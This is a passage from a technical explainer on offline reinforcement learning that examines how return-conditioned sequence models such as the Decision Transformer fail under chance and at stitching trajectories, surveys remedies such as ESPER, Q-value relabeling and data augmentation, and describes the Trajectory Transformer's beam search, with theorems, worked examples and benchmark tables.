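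One direction of the proof assumes that the environment responds as it did in the recorded episodes that ended in z. The network chooses actions with the same frequencies as those episodes, so it reproduces their distribution and always ends in z.

An earlier version of the theorem allowed policies that see only the current state, but *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. In it, an agent makes two choices in a row, each 0 or 1, in an environment with no randomness, and the policy is conditioned on the two choices matching. Among the episodes where they match, each choice is 0 half the time. A policy that cannot see its first choice therefore picks the second at random, and the two choices differ half the time. Paster and colleagues revised the theorem to require the full history, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

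### Conditioning on averages instead

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to replace the return with a label that contains no information about luck. The method of Paster and colleagues, called ESPER, does this in three steps:

1. A network reads each recorded trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. Training rewards it if the cluster helps a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalizes it if the cluster helps a third network predict the environment's next state.
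2. Another network learns the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. A Decision Transformer trains as usual, except that this average takes the place of the actual return.

The penalty in the first step removes luck from the clusters. Without the reward, the network could avoid the penalty by putting all trajectories into a single cluster. In the gambling game, a good solution has one cluster per action, so winning and losing small bets both get the label −2.5. Only the safe payment gets the label 1, so a user who asks for 1 now receives it.

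Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two harder games. In Connect Four, two players drop tiles into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to drop a tile into the rightmost column when it should. Half of the data comes from a nearly optimal player and half from one that stacks tiles on the right, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Winning either way gives a return of 1. In 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

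| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | about 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The highest possible average is 1 in all three. For the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, the paper gives 0.8 in its main results table but at most 0.2, or 60% of games won, in the text. The lower figure is probably right, since a feedforward network with the same return labels scored 0.24. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as expected from the argument about proportions, while ESPER came closer to its targets with more data.

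ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment changes, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When Paster and colleagues varied the settings in the gambling game, the agents whose clusters still contained information about luck did worse. Yang and colleagues add that ESPER doesn't account for randomness in the rewards, and that it gives two very different behaviors the same label if their average return is the same, so the policy may blend them.

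ESPER does the averaging over chance, the step that matters most for planning, before the final decision-making network starts training. That network still only matches actions to a number, so its good play in Connect Four is no evidence that it evaluates possible outcomes itself.

### How far the return can fall short of the target

Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on the damage that chance can do. Their first theorem says that, on average over starting states,

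target return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. At every step, the reward and next state must follow a fixed deterministic rule except with probability at most ε. The starting state can be arbitrarily random. The return coverage is α, meaning that from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes must have exactly the target return. The theorem also assumes that the target decreases by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer, and that the network has learned the ideal policy from unlimited data.

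Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, offers at most 10 points, and takes place in an environment that departs from its rule once in 10,000 steps. If 5% of the recorded episodes reach the target, the shortfall is at most 0.22 points. If only one episode in 10,000 reaches it, the bound is about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because only 10 are available. A target this rare may have been reached only through accidents. The bound divides ε by α because the risk depends on how common lucky successes are compared with all successes.

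If the problem is deterministic, coverage is positive, and the target equals the best achievable return, the bound is zero and the ideal policy is optimal. Return conditioning is therefore sound in principle for deterministic problems. Near-determinism is not enough by itself, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with another one-step game. One action always gives a reward of 0.9, and the other gives a reward of 1 with 10% probability. With a target of 1, the ideal policy always takes the second action and gets an average reward of 0.1. Setting the target to 0.9 would fix the problem in this game.

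In another of their examples no target works. Imagine two buttons, one that pays 1 with a probability of 90% and one that does so with a probability of 10%. Someone who mostly pressed the wrong one has left 1,000 recordings:

| Button | Presses | Returns of 1 | Returns of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |

Each button accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a target of 1 makes the ideal policy press them equally often, for an average return of 0.5. A target of 0 makes it press the bad button almost 99% of the time. These are the only possible returns, so no target makes the policy favor the better button, even though the recordings clearly show which one it is. Yang and colleagues trained return-conditioned and filtered-cloning policies on 1,000 samples from games of this kind, and both policies still pressed the two buttons about equally often.

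The policy that presses each button half the time is still a large improvement on the recorded player, who earned only 0.18. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this is a general property when the outcome is simply success or failure. Exact conditioning on success never does worse than the behavior policy, and in a one-step problem its relative improvement equals

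(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

The averages weight each action by how often the recorded player took it. For the two buttons this gives (0.24 / 0.18)², or about 1.78, which matches the 178% increase from 0.18 to 0.5. If the success rates are 49.5% and 50.5%, and the player pressed the buttons equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the gap to the better button. Russo describes conditioning on success as a cautious method that typically fails by hardly changing the recorded behavior.

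The guarantee does not cover users who define success as a high return when they care about the average return. In Russo's simulated example, 99 slot machines pay 0.5 on average but vary widely, and one reliably pays around 0.9. Imitating the pulls that paid more than a fairly high threshold works very well, because the reliable machine exceeds it most often. As the threshold rises further, the policy starts to favor the volatile machines and eventually does worse than random choice. This explains why a target of 5 is so harmful in the gambling game. It also suggests that the common practice of setting the target above anything the agent could plausibly earn is risky wherever chance affects returns.

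### Good returns that almost never occur

The other failure can occur even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which the first action leads to a good or a bad branch. Each step can earn 1 point in the good branch and half a point in the bad one. But the recorded player rarely took the rewarding action in the good branch and often took it in the bad one. The player's probability of collecting k points is proportional to 0.1ᵏ in the good branch and to 0.25ᵏ in the bad one.

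For a target of 5 points, the bad branch is therefore about 98 times as likely to have produced the return, and the ideal policy chooses it. The policy chooses the good branch only when the target is above H/2 points, because the bad branch cannot produce that much in H steps. The chance that a recorded episode reaches such a return is at most about 1 in 10^(H/2). With 20 steps, it would take on the order of 10 billion recorded episodes to see a single example.

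Dynamic programming avoids this problem because it needs only recordings of individual steps. A few dozen episodes would probably include one in which the player earned a point in the good branch, and from this the method could compute that repeating the action earns more.

A return-conditioned network might avoid the problem too, by generalizing from episodes with lower returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. Their recordings were random walks that drifted toward the top right, 100 of them with 400 steps each. They labeled this behavior with three different reward functions:

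- The dense reward is 1 inside the goal and declines gradually with distance from it.
- The sparse reward is 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 inside the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal will usually spend more time in the ring than in the goal and end with a negative return. Positive returns are extremely rare or absent in these data. With this reward, neither the Decision Transformer nor the feedforward return-conditioned network learned to achieve a positive return with any of the several targets tried for each. Both also struggled with the sparse reward. They performed well with the dense reward, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a stable dynamic-programming method.

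This is more direct evidence against planning in the trained networks than the gambling game provides, because good decisions in that game would have raised the training loss. Here, a target of 100 points had probably never occurred in the training data, so the data did not determine what the network should do when given that target. A network that had learned where the rewards were and how the point moves could have crossed the ring quickly and stayed in the goal for the rest of the episode without raising the training loss, but these networks did not do so. However, a hundred random walks are little data for learning a model of the world, and a larger network with more varied data might behave differently.

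The same pattern appeared on more realistic data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning could fail badly in the larger D4RL mazes, where a simulated ant must reach a goal. The mazes are deterministic, but few recorded walks lead from start to goal. Return-conditioned networks did well when trained on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, where every episode was fairly good and the dynamic-programming methods had too few states to learn from. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the performance of the dynamic-programming methods recovered.

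### Repairs for chance and for opponents

Yang and colleagues state that an optimal policy should maximize over its own actions and average over everything it doesn't control. Return conditioning violates this principle. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, replaces the target return with a learned code that summarizes the future of an episode. A training penalty removes any information the code carries about rewards or next states beyond what can be predicted from the history and the latest action. They prove that, if training succeeds perfectly, a policy conditioned on such a code earns, on average, the return the method predicts for it.

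Dichotomy of Control tests its method on FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice on which the agent often slides sideways. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over plain behavior cloning, while the new method still performed reasonably well. The paper acknowledges that the method does not solve stitching.

At test time, a program samples many codes from a learned distribution, a separate network estimates the average return for each, and the program gives the policy network the code with the highest estimate. This resembles planning more than anything in the original Decision Transformer does, because the system generates possible futures and compares their expected returns. But programmers wrote the comparison step, which runs only once, at the start of the episode, and the policy network receives only the selected code.

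A simpler fix avoids modeling the environment. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks to predict the return, one of which also sees the newest state. Where their predictions differ a lot, chance has just had a large influence. In these stretches, such as at a busy intersection, the method hides the return and the policy imitates the expert. Elsewhere the policy conditions on the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch. In a simulator, this raised driving scores by 5.2 points over strong competitors in familiar scenarios and by 6.5 in new ones. The gain comes partly from not pursuing a return when the driver can't control the outcome.

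Opponents create a related problem, since a recorded player may have won only because the other side played badly. Averaging over the recorded opponent's moves, as ESPER does, helps only if the next opponent plays similarly. Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, therefore label each action with its worst-case return, assuming that the opponent replies as harmfully as possible and the player then continues as well as possible:

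Q(s, a) = min over replies b of [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the state after the opponent's reply. The method learns these values with a form of dynamic programming, working backward through the recorded steps. It then trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels.

In Connect Four, this method averaged a return of 0.02 against an opponent that played the best move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise, compared with −0.42 for ESPER and −0.57 for the original Decision Transformer. Against a perfect opponent, all three lost virtually every game, even though they moved first and the first player can force a win. Worst-case labels evidently made the policy more robust without enabling it to find a winning line.

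The worst-case labels are too optimistic when a game has both an opponent and randomness. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example in which two safe actions return 8. If the opponent replies well, a third action has a 90% chance of leading to a position worth 5 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth 15. The third action's worst-case average is 6, but the 2024 method can base its label on the rare 15 and choose that action over the safe ones. The 2025 version averages over the possible next positions before taking the minimum over the opponent's replies, and it had the highest worst-case returns across five small artificial games.

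With these labels, a Decision Transformer can act on averages and on an opponent's best replies without computing either, because the separate value-learning stage does the maximizing, minimizing and averaging before the transformer is trained.

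## Tests of whether these models stitch trajectories

Stitching, or combining parts of different recorded trajectories into new behavior, does not prove that a network plans, because a lookup table can do it too. Failure to stitch is more informative, because a network that planned well on the task should be able to do it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls stitching the Decision Transformer's central limitation.

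### Two sets of recordings that share one state

Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, and two decisions per episode. Everything in the example is deterministic. The delivery robot's world is a version of it, with the dock as s₀, the lobby as s₁ and the corridor as s₂. The recordings come from two sources:

- Episodes from one source start at s₀ and take a random first action. Half of them reach s₂, where they always take the bad action and earn nothing.
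- Episodes from the other source start at s₁, go to s₂ and take the good action there, for a reward of 1.

At test time the agent starts at s₀. As in the robot's world, dynamic programming finds the route to the reward because it combines all the data recorded at s₂, regardless of source.

The return-conditioned policy for a target of 1 is again undefined at the start, because every recorded episode from s₀ has a return of 0. The Bayes formula defines the policy at s₂, but the agent has to reach s₂ first. With a target of 0, the policy is defined at s₀ and the agent goes to s₂ half the time, but the target is still 0 there, so it takes the bad action. A user could succeed 50% of the time by requesting 0 at s₀ and 1 at s₂, but this departs from the standard countdown and requires knowing where to switch.

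Even that trick fails if the network conditions on the full history, as the Decision Transformer does. No recorded episode that began at s₀ earned a return of 1, so the data don't determine the decision at s₂ either. All the examples with that history end in the bad action.

A trained network might still generalize beyond its data, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in their simulated plane, adding a wall and giving a reward only at the goal. In an easy dataset, some walks go upward from the start and others go from the left side to the goal. RvS, the feedforward return-conditioned network of Emmons and colleagues, did almost as well as the dynamic-programming methods and better than filtered cloning. The Decision Transformer failed completely because it continued to the top of the area, as the recorded walks from the start did.

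The researchers then added walks that lead from the start to the right, away from the useful route. With these added, RvS failed too, doing no better than filtered cloning. On the easy dataset, it had apparently just followed the usual behavior until it reached states where conditioning on the return led it to the goal. TD3+BC, a dynamic-programming method with an added cloning term, also struggled on the hard dataset, so the difficulty is not unique to return conditioning.

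*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about this limitation. Both hold in deterministic environments whose recordings include every action in every state. The first covers networks that receive one step at a time and learn from separate triples of state, return-to-go and action. The paper constructs two environments that have different rewards but produce the same triples. No network trained on these triples can perform well in both environments, whatever it computes internally, and in one of them its return is at least half a point below the best possible.

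That argument doesn't apply to a transformer that sees whole trajectories, because it could work out the rewards from successive return tokens. The theorem for the Decision Transformer instead assumes that the model responds to an unfamiliar input with a mixture of the recorded behaviors, so it sometimes takes the wrong first action. A transformer that planned internally would violate this assumption, so the theorem can't rule out planning. Only experiments can show whether trained models satisfy the assumption.

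### Stitching as generalization to new combinations

Researchers use the word "stitching" for several abilities. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, distinguish three:

1. preferring a good path that is rare in the data to a worse one that is common
2. evaluating policies other than those that collected the data, and improving on them over several rounds
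3. finding a path between two states that never occur in the same trajectory, even in unlimited data

Ghugare and colleagues study the ability to find paths between states that never appear in the same training trajectory, which they call combinatorial generalization. Most of their experiments replace the target return with a goal state. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and a later state from the same trajectory.

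Their definition starts from a dataset that several policies β_h collected, where h stands for whatever distinguishes them, such as the operator. Each trajectory follows one policy from start to finish. Cloning the pooled data gives a policy that can switch between operators at every step:

β(a | s) = Σ β_h(a | s) · P(h | s), summed over all h

Combinatorial generalization is the difference between the success rate on state-goal pairs drawn from the trajectories of this pooled clone and the success rate on pairs drawn from the original recordings. These pairs can differ even though, by a known theorem, the clone visits each state as often overall as the recorded policies do, once visits are discounted over time.

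A five-state example shows that a cloned policy's futures can differ from those in the recordings it was trained on. The recordings come from two policies. One moves right from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and the other moves up from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. The clone chooses at random between the two directions in state 3, so half of its trajectories from state 2 end in state 4, while no recorded trajectory from state 2 does. If each further step reduces a state's weight by a factor γ, state 4 has a weight of γ²/2 among the clone's futures from state 2. That is about 40% for γ = 0.9, compared with zero in the recordings, however many are collected. Dynamic programming can carry the value of reaching state 4 back through state 3 to state 2, but supervised training gives no guarantee about what a network will do in state 2 when given state 4 as its goal.

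Ghugare and colleagues trained ten Decision Transformers on a similar five-state problem, and three of them reached the new goal. Those three ignored the goal at the starting state and always moved up, while the other seven ignored the state when given that goal and always moved right. The researchers confirmed this by showing that varying the ignored input didn't change the output. They then altered the data so that the correct action at the start depended on the goal, and all ten networks failed. In a seven-state problem, the same kind of change reduced the number of successful networks from ten to zero.

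So the networks that passed had learned a shortcut that happened to give the right answer. This is unusually clear evidence against planning, since a planner would need to use both the state and the goal. But the evidence comes from tiny problems and from models given a goal instead of a target return.

### Mazes that require a new combination

Many researchers had used the D4RL mazes to test stitching. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the state-goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training trajectories. The recorded direction of movement also depended largely on location. In the top row of the smallest maze, for example, the recorded policy always moved right, so a network could often choose well without using the goal. Good results on these mazes therefore don't require stitching.

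The team collected new data in the same small, medium and large mazes, once with a ball that the agent pushes around and once with a simulated ant. Each recorded policy moved between randomly chosen points within its own region of the maze, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Each test started in one region and had its goal in another. Both the Decision Transformer and RvS struggled with these tests. In the ball mazes, training the Decision Transformer on 10 million steps, ten times as many as before, hardly improved its success rate, and extra layers had no effect.

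A change to the training data worked much better. Temporal data augmentation changes some of the goals that the network sees in training:

1. Take a recorded state and action, and a goal that the trajectory reached later.
2. With probability ½, find a state similar to that goal, usually in another trajectory, by grouping all the recorded states into clusters beforehand.
3. Replace the goal with a state that comes later in that other trajectory, and keep the action.

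In the five-state example, the network might start with "in state 2, with goal 3, move up". State 3 also lies on the path to state 4, so the new training example is "in state 2, with goal 4, move up".

The augmentation improved both networks on five of the six mazes. It also improved RvS on all four tasks in which the agent sees only images, and the Decision Transformer on three of them. Across the ten tasks, success rates rose by up to a factor of 2.5. One of the image tasks uses returns instead of goals. The agent can collect two keys for a reward of 1 each, but each recorded policy collected only one, and the networks are tested with a target return of 2.

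The architecture and the loss stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the new examples. The augmentation joins the trajectories before the network trains on them, and the network then imitates the result. The method also needs a measure of which states are close together. Straight-line distance worked surprisingly well, even for images, but *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such approaches mostly suit single tasks or simple goal spaces. It joins the segments in an explicit graph instead.

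Plain cloning has the same weakness on OGBench, a newer benchmark that includes datasets made for stitching. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) reports that goal-conditioned cloning generalizes moderately well in OGBench's smaller mazes but struggles in the larger ones. Its remedy is also to generate new goals for the training data. *ASTRO* (2025) generates whole stitched trajectories using a model of how the environment responds, and other methods generate them with diffusion models.

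Another remedy is to change what the network represents. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) adds a training objective that aligns the network's representations of states with how the environment moves between them. With this objective, goal-conditioned cloning did better on average on OGBench than the other methods compared. The network does the generalizing here, but it needed an objective that ordinary return-conditioned training lacks. A representation of which states lead to which could support planning, but a network can also use it to choose a direction without considering a specific route.

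### The AntMaze benchmark

Researchers who argue that return-conditioned models cannot stitch cite AntMaze more often than any other part of D4RL. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The recorded walks connect random places in the "diverse" datasets and hand-picked places in the "play" datasets. The score is the percentage of successful episodes.

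The usual comparison is with implicit Q-learning (IQL). Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed it to do dynamic programming without estimating the value of actions that the data don't contain. It alternates between two estimates:

V(s) minimizes the average of |τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · V(s′)

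The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions in a state. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. Suppose no dock episode ended in a delivery. The corridor data then contain 100 right turns worth 1 and 50 left turns worth 0, so their average value is 0.67. With τ = 0.9, V is about 0.95, and this also becomes the value of driving in from the dock. IQL then trains a policy to clone the recorded actions, giving much more weight to those whose value exceeds V. The policy network therefore also imitates, and the stitching happens while IQL learns the values.

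*IDQL* (2023) lists the following scores:

| Maze and data | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62.8 | 59.2 | 78.6 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 50.2 | 53.0 | 71.4 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 5.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 9.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

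The Decision Transformer never reached the goal in the medium and large mazes, while IQL did so in 40% to 71% of episodes. But TD3+BC, which also uses dynamic programming, did almost as badly as the Decision Transformer, so dynamic programming is evidently not enough by itself. Part of the gap may also come from tuning. *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL* (2023) points out that IQL and CQL subtract 1 from the rewards in AntMaze, and that IQL also uses other settings that most earlier methods don't.

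The Decision Transformer's zeros on the D4RL mazes may have causes other than a failure to stitch. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs already occur together in the data, so a model could fail for other reasons, such as low return coverage, since few of the recorded walks earn the reward. They also note that supervised methods have achieved excellent results on these mazes. The zeros are strong evidence that the Decision Transformer does not plan a route in these mazes, but they are weaker evidence about stitching than results from the purpose-built datasets.

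### Learning from whole outcomes

Methods that learn values differ in the same way as dynamic programming and return conditioning. A temporal-difference method updates its estimate from its own estimate for the next step, while a Monte Carlo method waits for the return that actually followed:

temporal difference: Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Monte Carlo: Q(s, a) ← observed return

Return conditioning, like Monte Carlo learning, labels each action with the outcome of the whole trajectory. Most researchers have assumed that only temporal-difference methods can stitch. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki et al., 2025) questions this assumption because trajectories in realistic, high-dimensional environments almost never pass through exactly the same state. Temporal-difference methods therefore also depend on the network to treat similar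 states alike, and a network that does this well might stitch without temporal-difference learning.

Their test environment is a grid without walls, in which an agent picks up boxes and puts them down at given positions. They use it in two ways:

- In Quarters, the agent learns to move boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one. At test time it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by way of an adjacent one.
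- In Few-to-Many, some boxes are already in place during training. At test time none are, so the agent has to move more boxes than it ever did in training.

The agents collect their own 500 million steps of data, so none of them is an offline sequence model. They are conditioned on goals rather than target returns, and they choose actions by estimated value.

Quarters gave the expected result. With one box, a temporal-difference agent (DQN) was nearly perfect on the diagonal task, while both Monte Carlo agents did far worse than in training. DQN's advantage shrank as boxes were added, and with four boxes its success rate on the diagonal task fell to zero. One reason is that the agent sometimes carried one box straight toward the opposite corner and left the others behind, creating a position it had never seen in training.

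In Few-to-Many, the agent can solve the test without leaving familiar positions, and Monte Carlo agents did well. One of them, contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), still performed well with four boxes after training that required it to move only three. In a three-box version where training required moving two, every method except the Monte Carlo version of DQN lost little performance at test time. The researchers think this version of DQN explored too little.

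The standard network for estimating values had two hidden layers of 256 units. Replacing it with one that had eight layers of 1,024 units considerably narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that network size matters more than the choice between the two methods.

That conclusion depends on Few-to-Many, the only setting in which network size varied. An agent might solve this task by repeating one skill, moving a misplaced box to a free target until none are left, without connecting two separately learned routes. Quarters is closer to the three-state counterexample, and the Monte Carlo agents failed there even with one box. They might do better with larger networks, but the experiment didn't test this.

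The result weakens the argument that a model trained on whole outcomes in principle cannot stitch. Its implications are less clear for the Decision Transformer, which did not improve when Ghugare's team added layers. The box-moving agents had 50 times as much data as the largest of those runs, and they could try out their policies and learn from the results, which an offline model cannot do.

### Where the remedies join the trajectories

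Several variants of the Decision Transformer are designed to stitch trajectories. Besides the ones below, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* lists designs that generate intermediate waypoints or optimize a hierarchy of policies.

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, change the return labels. They first learn a value V for each state with CQL. Then they go through each trajectory from the end to the beginning and replace the recorded return-to-go wherever the learned value is higher:

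R̂ₜ₋₁ ← rₜ₋₁ + max(R̂ₜ, V(sₜ))

An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels. In the delivery example without successful dock episodes, every episode in which an operator drove in and turned left has a return of 0. But the corridor has a value of about 1 because the lobby operators turned right there, so "drive in" gets a label of about 1, and the left turn that followed keeps its label of 0. A robot at the dock with a target of 1 now has examples of driving in to imitate.

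Yamagata and colleagues tested the method on Maze2D, a set of D4RL mazes in which a point moves to a goal. In an open area without inner walls, the Decision Transformer did about as well as CQL. In the mazes, with a reward only at the goal, the scores were:

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning Decision Transformer | With discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
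| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The last column shows results after correcting for a mismatch in discounting. CQL discounts later rewards, but the recorded returns are undiscounted, so the learned values are often too low to replace the old labels. For the large maze, the correction needed a different discount, which the researchers chose with access to the environment.

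The researchers also removed the best trajectories from a D4RL hopper dataset. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining trajectory, and the Decision Transformer never did. When trained with the new labels, the Decision Transformer exceeded the best remaining trajectory once 40% or 50% of the trajectories had been removed. The stitching happens entirely in CQL and the relabeling, before the transformer is trained. *QHyer* (2026) likewise gives its sequence model estimated action values instead of recorded returns, and shows an agent in a medium AntMaze crossing regions recorded by three different policies.

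Even after relabeling, if the history shows that the robot came from the dock, the only matching examples in the corridor are left turns labeled 0, so the transformer has no example to follow for a target of 1. In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) address this by shortening the history at test time. They train the network to estimate, for each length of history, the highest return that followed it in the data. At every step, a program compares several lengths, picks the one with the highest estimate and passes only that part of the history to the network. In the corridor, the estimate is 0 if the history includes the dock and 1 if it does not, so the program leaves the dock out and the robot turns right.

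But the estimates come from recorded returns, which are all 0 at the dock. The method therefore gives the robot no reason to drive in rather than wait, and in this example the robot would deliver only about half the time. A shorter history fixes only the decision in the corridor, while relabeling fixes the one at the dock.

On six D4RL locomotion datasets, the Elastic Decision Transformer averaged 63.4, against 52.5 for the original Decision Transformer, 45.5 for the Q-learning version and 66.7 for IQL. On one hopper dataset with recordings of mixed quality, it scored 89.0 when it adjusted its history length, compared with 67.6 with a fixed history of 20 steps and 62.6 with one of 5. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to stitching, but they tested the method on locomotion and Atari games, where a model can also improve by copying good behavior more consistently. Where it does stitch, a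 handwritten search uses the network's estimates to choose among histories, but does not compare possible future actions.

Model-based return conditioning, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, comes closest to planning. It works as follows:

1. One network learns to predict the next state and reward, and another learns to clone the recorded behavior from the current state alone.
2. A program lets the clone act in the learned model of the environment and records complete imagined trajectories.
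3. It keeps only those with a higher predicted return than any trajectory in the original data.
4. A return-conditioned network trains on the trajectories that remain.

The clone can switch between operators wherever their paths meet, so some imagined trajectories combine parts of several recordings. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a maze where half of the recorded trajectories take a detour to the goal and the other half start along the shortcut but stop partway. The best recorded trajectory scored 71.8. The new method averaged 91.5, the Decision Transformer 57.2, and filtered cloning 54.0. CQL averaged 34.8, which is another sign that dynamic programming with neural networks does not reliably stitch.

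They also trained a simulated robot arm on two-phase tasks, where each recording shows only one phase. The new method succeeded in 48% to 68% of episodes, depending on the task, and the Decision Transformer never succeeded. The clone alone managed 61% on one task, in which the robot has to close one drawer, open another and take out an object. Like the state-only clone at the dock, it often succeeded by plain imitation. It had no access to returns and continued with the second phase when it reached a state where the first was complete.

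The full system plans in a meaningful sense, because it generates possible futures, predicts their returns and selects the best. But it does this before the final network is trained, and programmers wrote the selection rule. When that network acts, it imitates trajectories that the rest of the system has already joined and selected.

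## The Trajectory Transformer and diffusion planners

Unlike the model-based method of Zhou and colleagues, the Trajectory Transformer and the diffusion planners generate trajectories when the agent needs to act. Each trajectory is a possible future, including its states, which the agent then follows. The question is how much of the planning the trained network does itself.

### Beam search over predicted trajectories

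The Trajectory Transformer appeared at the same time as the Decision Transformer and uses the same GPT architecture. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, trained it to predict everything in a recording, not only the actions. They first turned each number into a token by sorting it into one of a fixed set of bins. A state with N dimensions, such as joint angles and speeds, becomes N tokens, and an action with M dimensions becomes M tokens. With the reward, one time step looks like this:

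s¹ₜ, …, sᴺₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᴹₜ, rₜ

Training maximizes the log-probability of every token given all the tokens before it:

L = Σₜ [ Σᵢ log P(sⁱₜ | earlier tokens) + Σⱼ log P(aʲₜ | earlier tokens) + log P(rₜ | earlier tokens) ]

The state terms train the network to predict how the environment responds, and the action terms train it to imitate the behavior policy. In tasks with rewards, a return-to-go token follows each reward, and the network learns to predict that too.

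Left to itself, the network continues a trajectory much as the recorded policy would have. To get better behavior, a program runs beam search, a procedure that language software uses to find probable sentences. It works with a fixed number of candidate trajectories:

1. The network extends each candidate with several likely next steps, each complete with state, action, reward and return-to-go.
2. The program adds up the predicted rewards along each candidate, plus the predicted return-to-go at its end.
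3. It keeps the candidates with the highest totals and discards the rest.
4. After a set number of steps, the agent carries out the first action of the best candidate, and the search starts again from the new state.

The system as a whole plans by explicit search. The network generates the candidates and predicts their outcomes, and handwritten code compares them. A planner that tries arbitrary actions tends to find ones for which the learned model wrongly predicts a high reward. Janner and colleagues avoid this by considering only actions to which the network, trained on recorded behavior, assigns a high probability.

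Suppose again that none of the delivery robot's recorded episodes from the dock ended in a delivery. If the network predicts from the latest state alone, it gives a right turn in the corridor a probability of two thirds and predicts a reward of 1 after it. A search that looks two steps ahead will then find "drive in, turn right", which no recorded trajectory from the dock contains. If the network relies on the whole history, the right turn may never appear among the candidates, because every recorded robot that came from the dock turned left. A search that looks one step ahead fails in either case because it depends on the predicted return-to-go, and the recorded return-to-go was always 0 after a robot drove in from the dock.

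### What the network learned to forecast

Janner and colleagues tested the forecasts on a simulated humanoid, which has a much more complicated body than the hopper or the half-cheetah. They trained the network on recordings of a single policy and had it generate 100 steps. The predicted movements looked the same as the real ones. For comparison, they tuned a standard ensemble of feedforward networks that predict one step at a time, but its predictions stayed accurate for no more than a few dozen steps.

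These forecasts are less like internal planning than they may seem. The network produces them one token at a time and takes each token back as input, so the 100 steps are generated outside the network over thousands of passes. They also predict only what one particular policy would do, which is easier than predicting the results of any action an agent might consider.

When the state was fully visible, a version of the transformer limited to one past step was about as accurate, so long memory does not explain the accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the architecture and to predicting the state one dimension at a time. Longer context became more useful when they hid each dimension of every state with 50% probability, as one would expect if it fills in missing information.

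They also looked at the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each prediction draws on each earlier token, and found two main patterns on the hopper task. In one, predictions draw almost entirely on the previous step. In the other, each state dimension draws on the same dimension at several earlier steps, and actions draw more on past actions than on past states, which the researchers compare to the smoothing of actions in some planning algorithms. Neither pattern is evidence for or against look-ahead, since the network can attend only to earlier tokens. Any representation of future moves would have to be in the activations, and we can't tell what those contain from attention weights.

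### What the search adds

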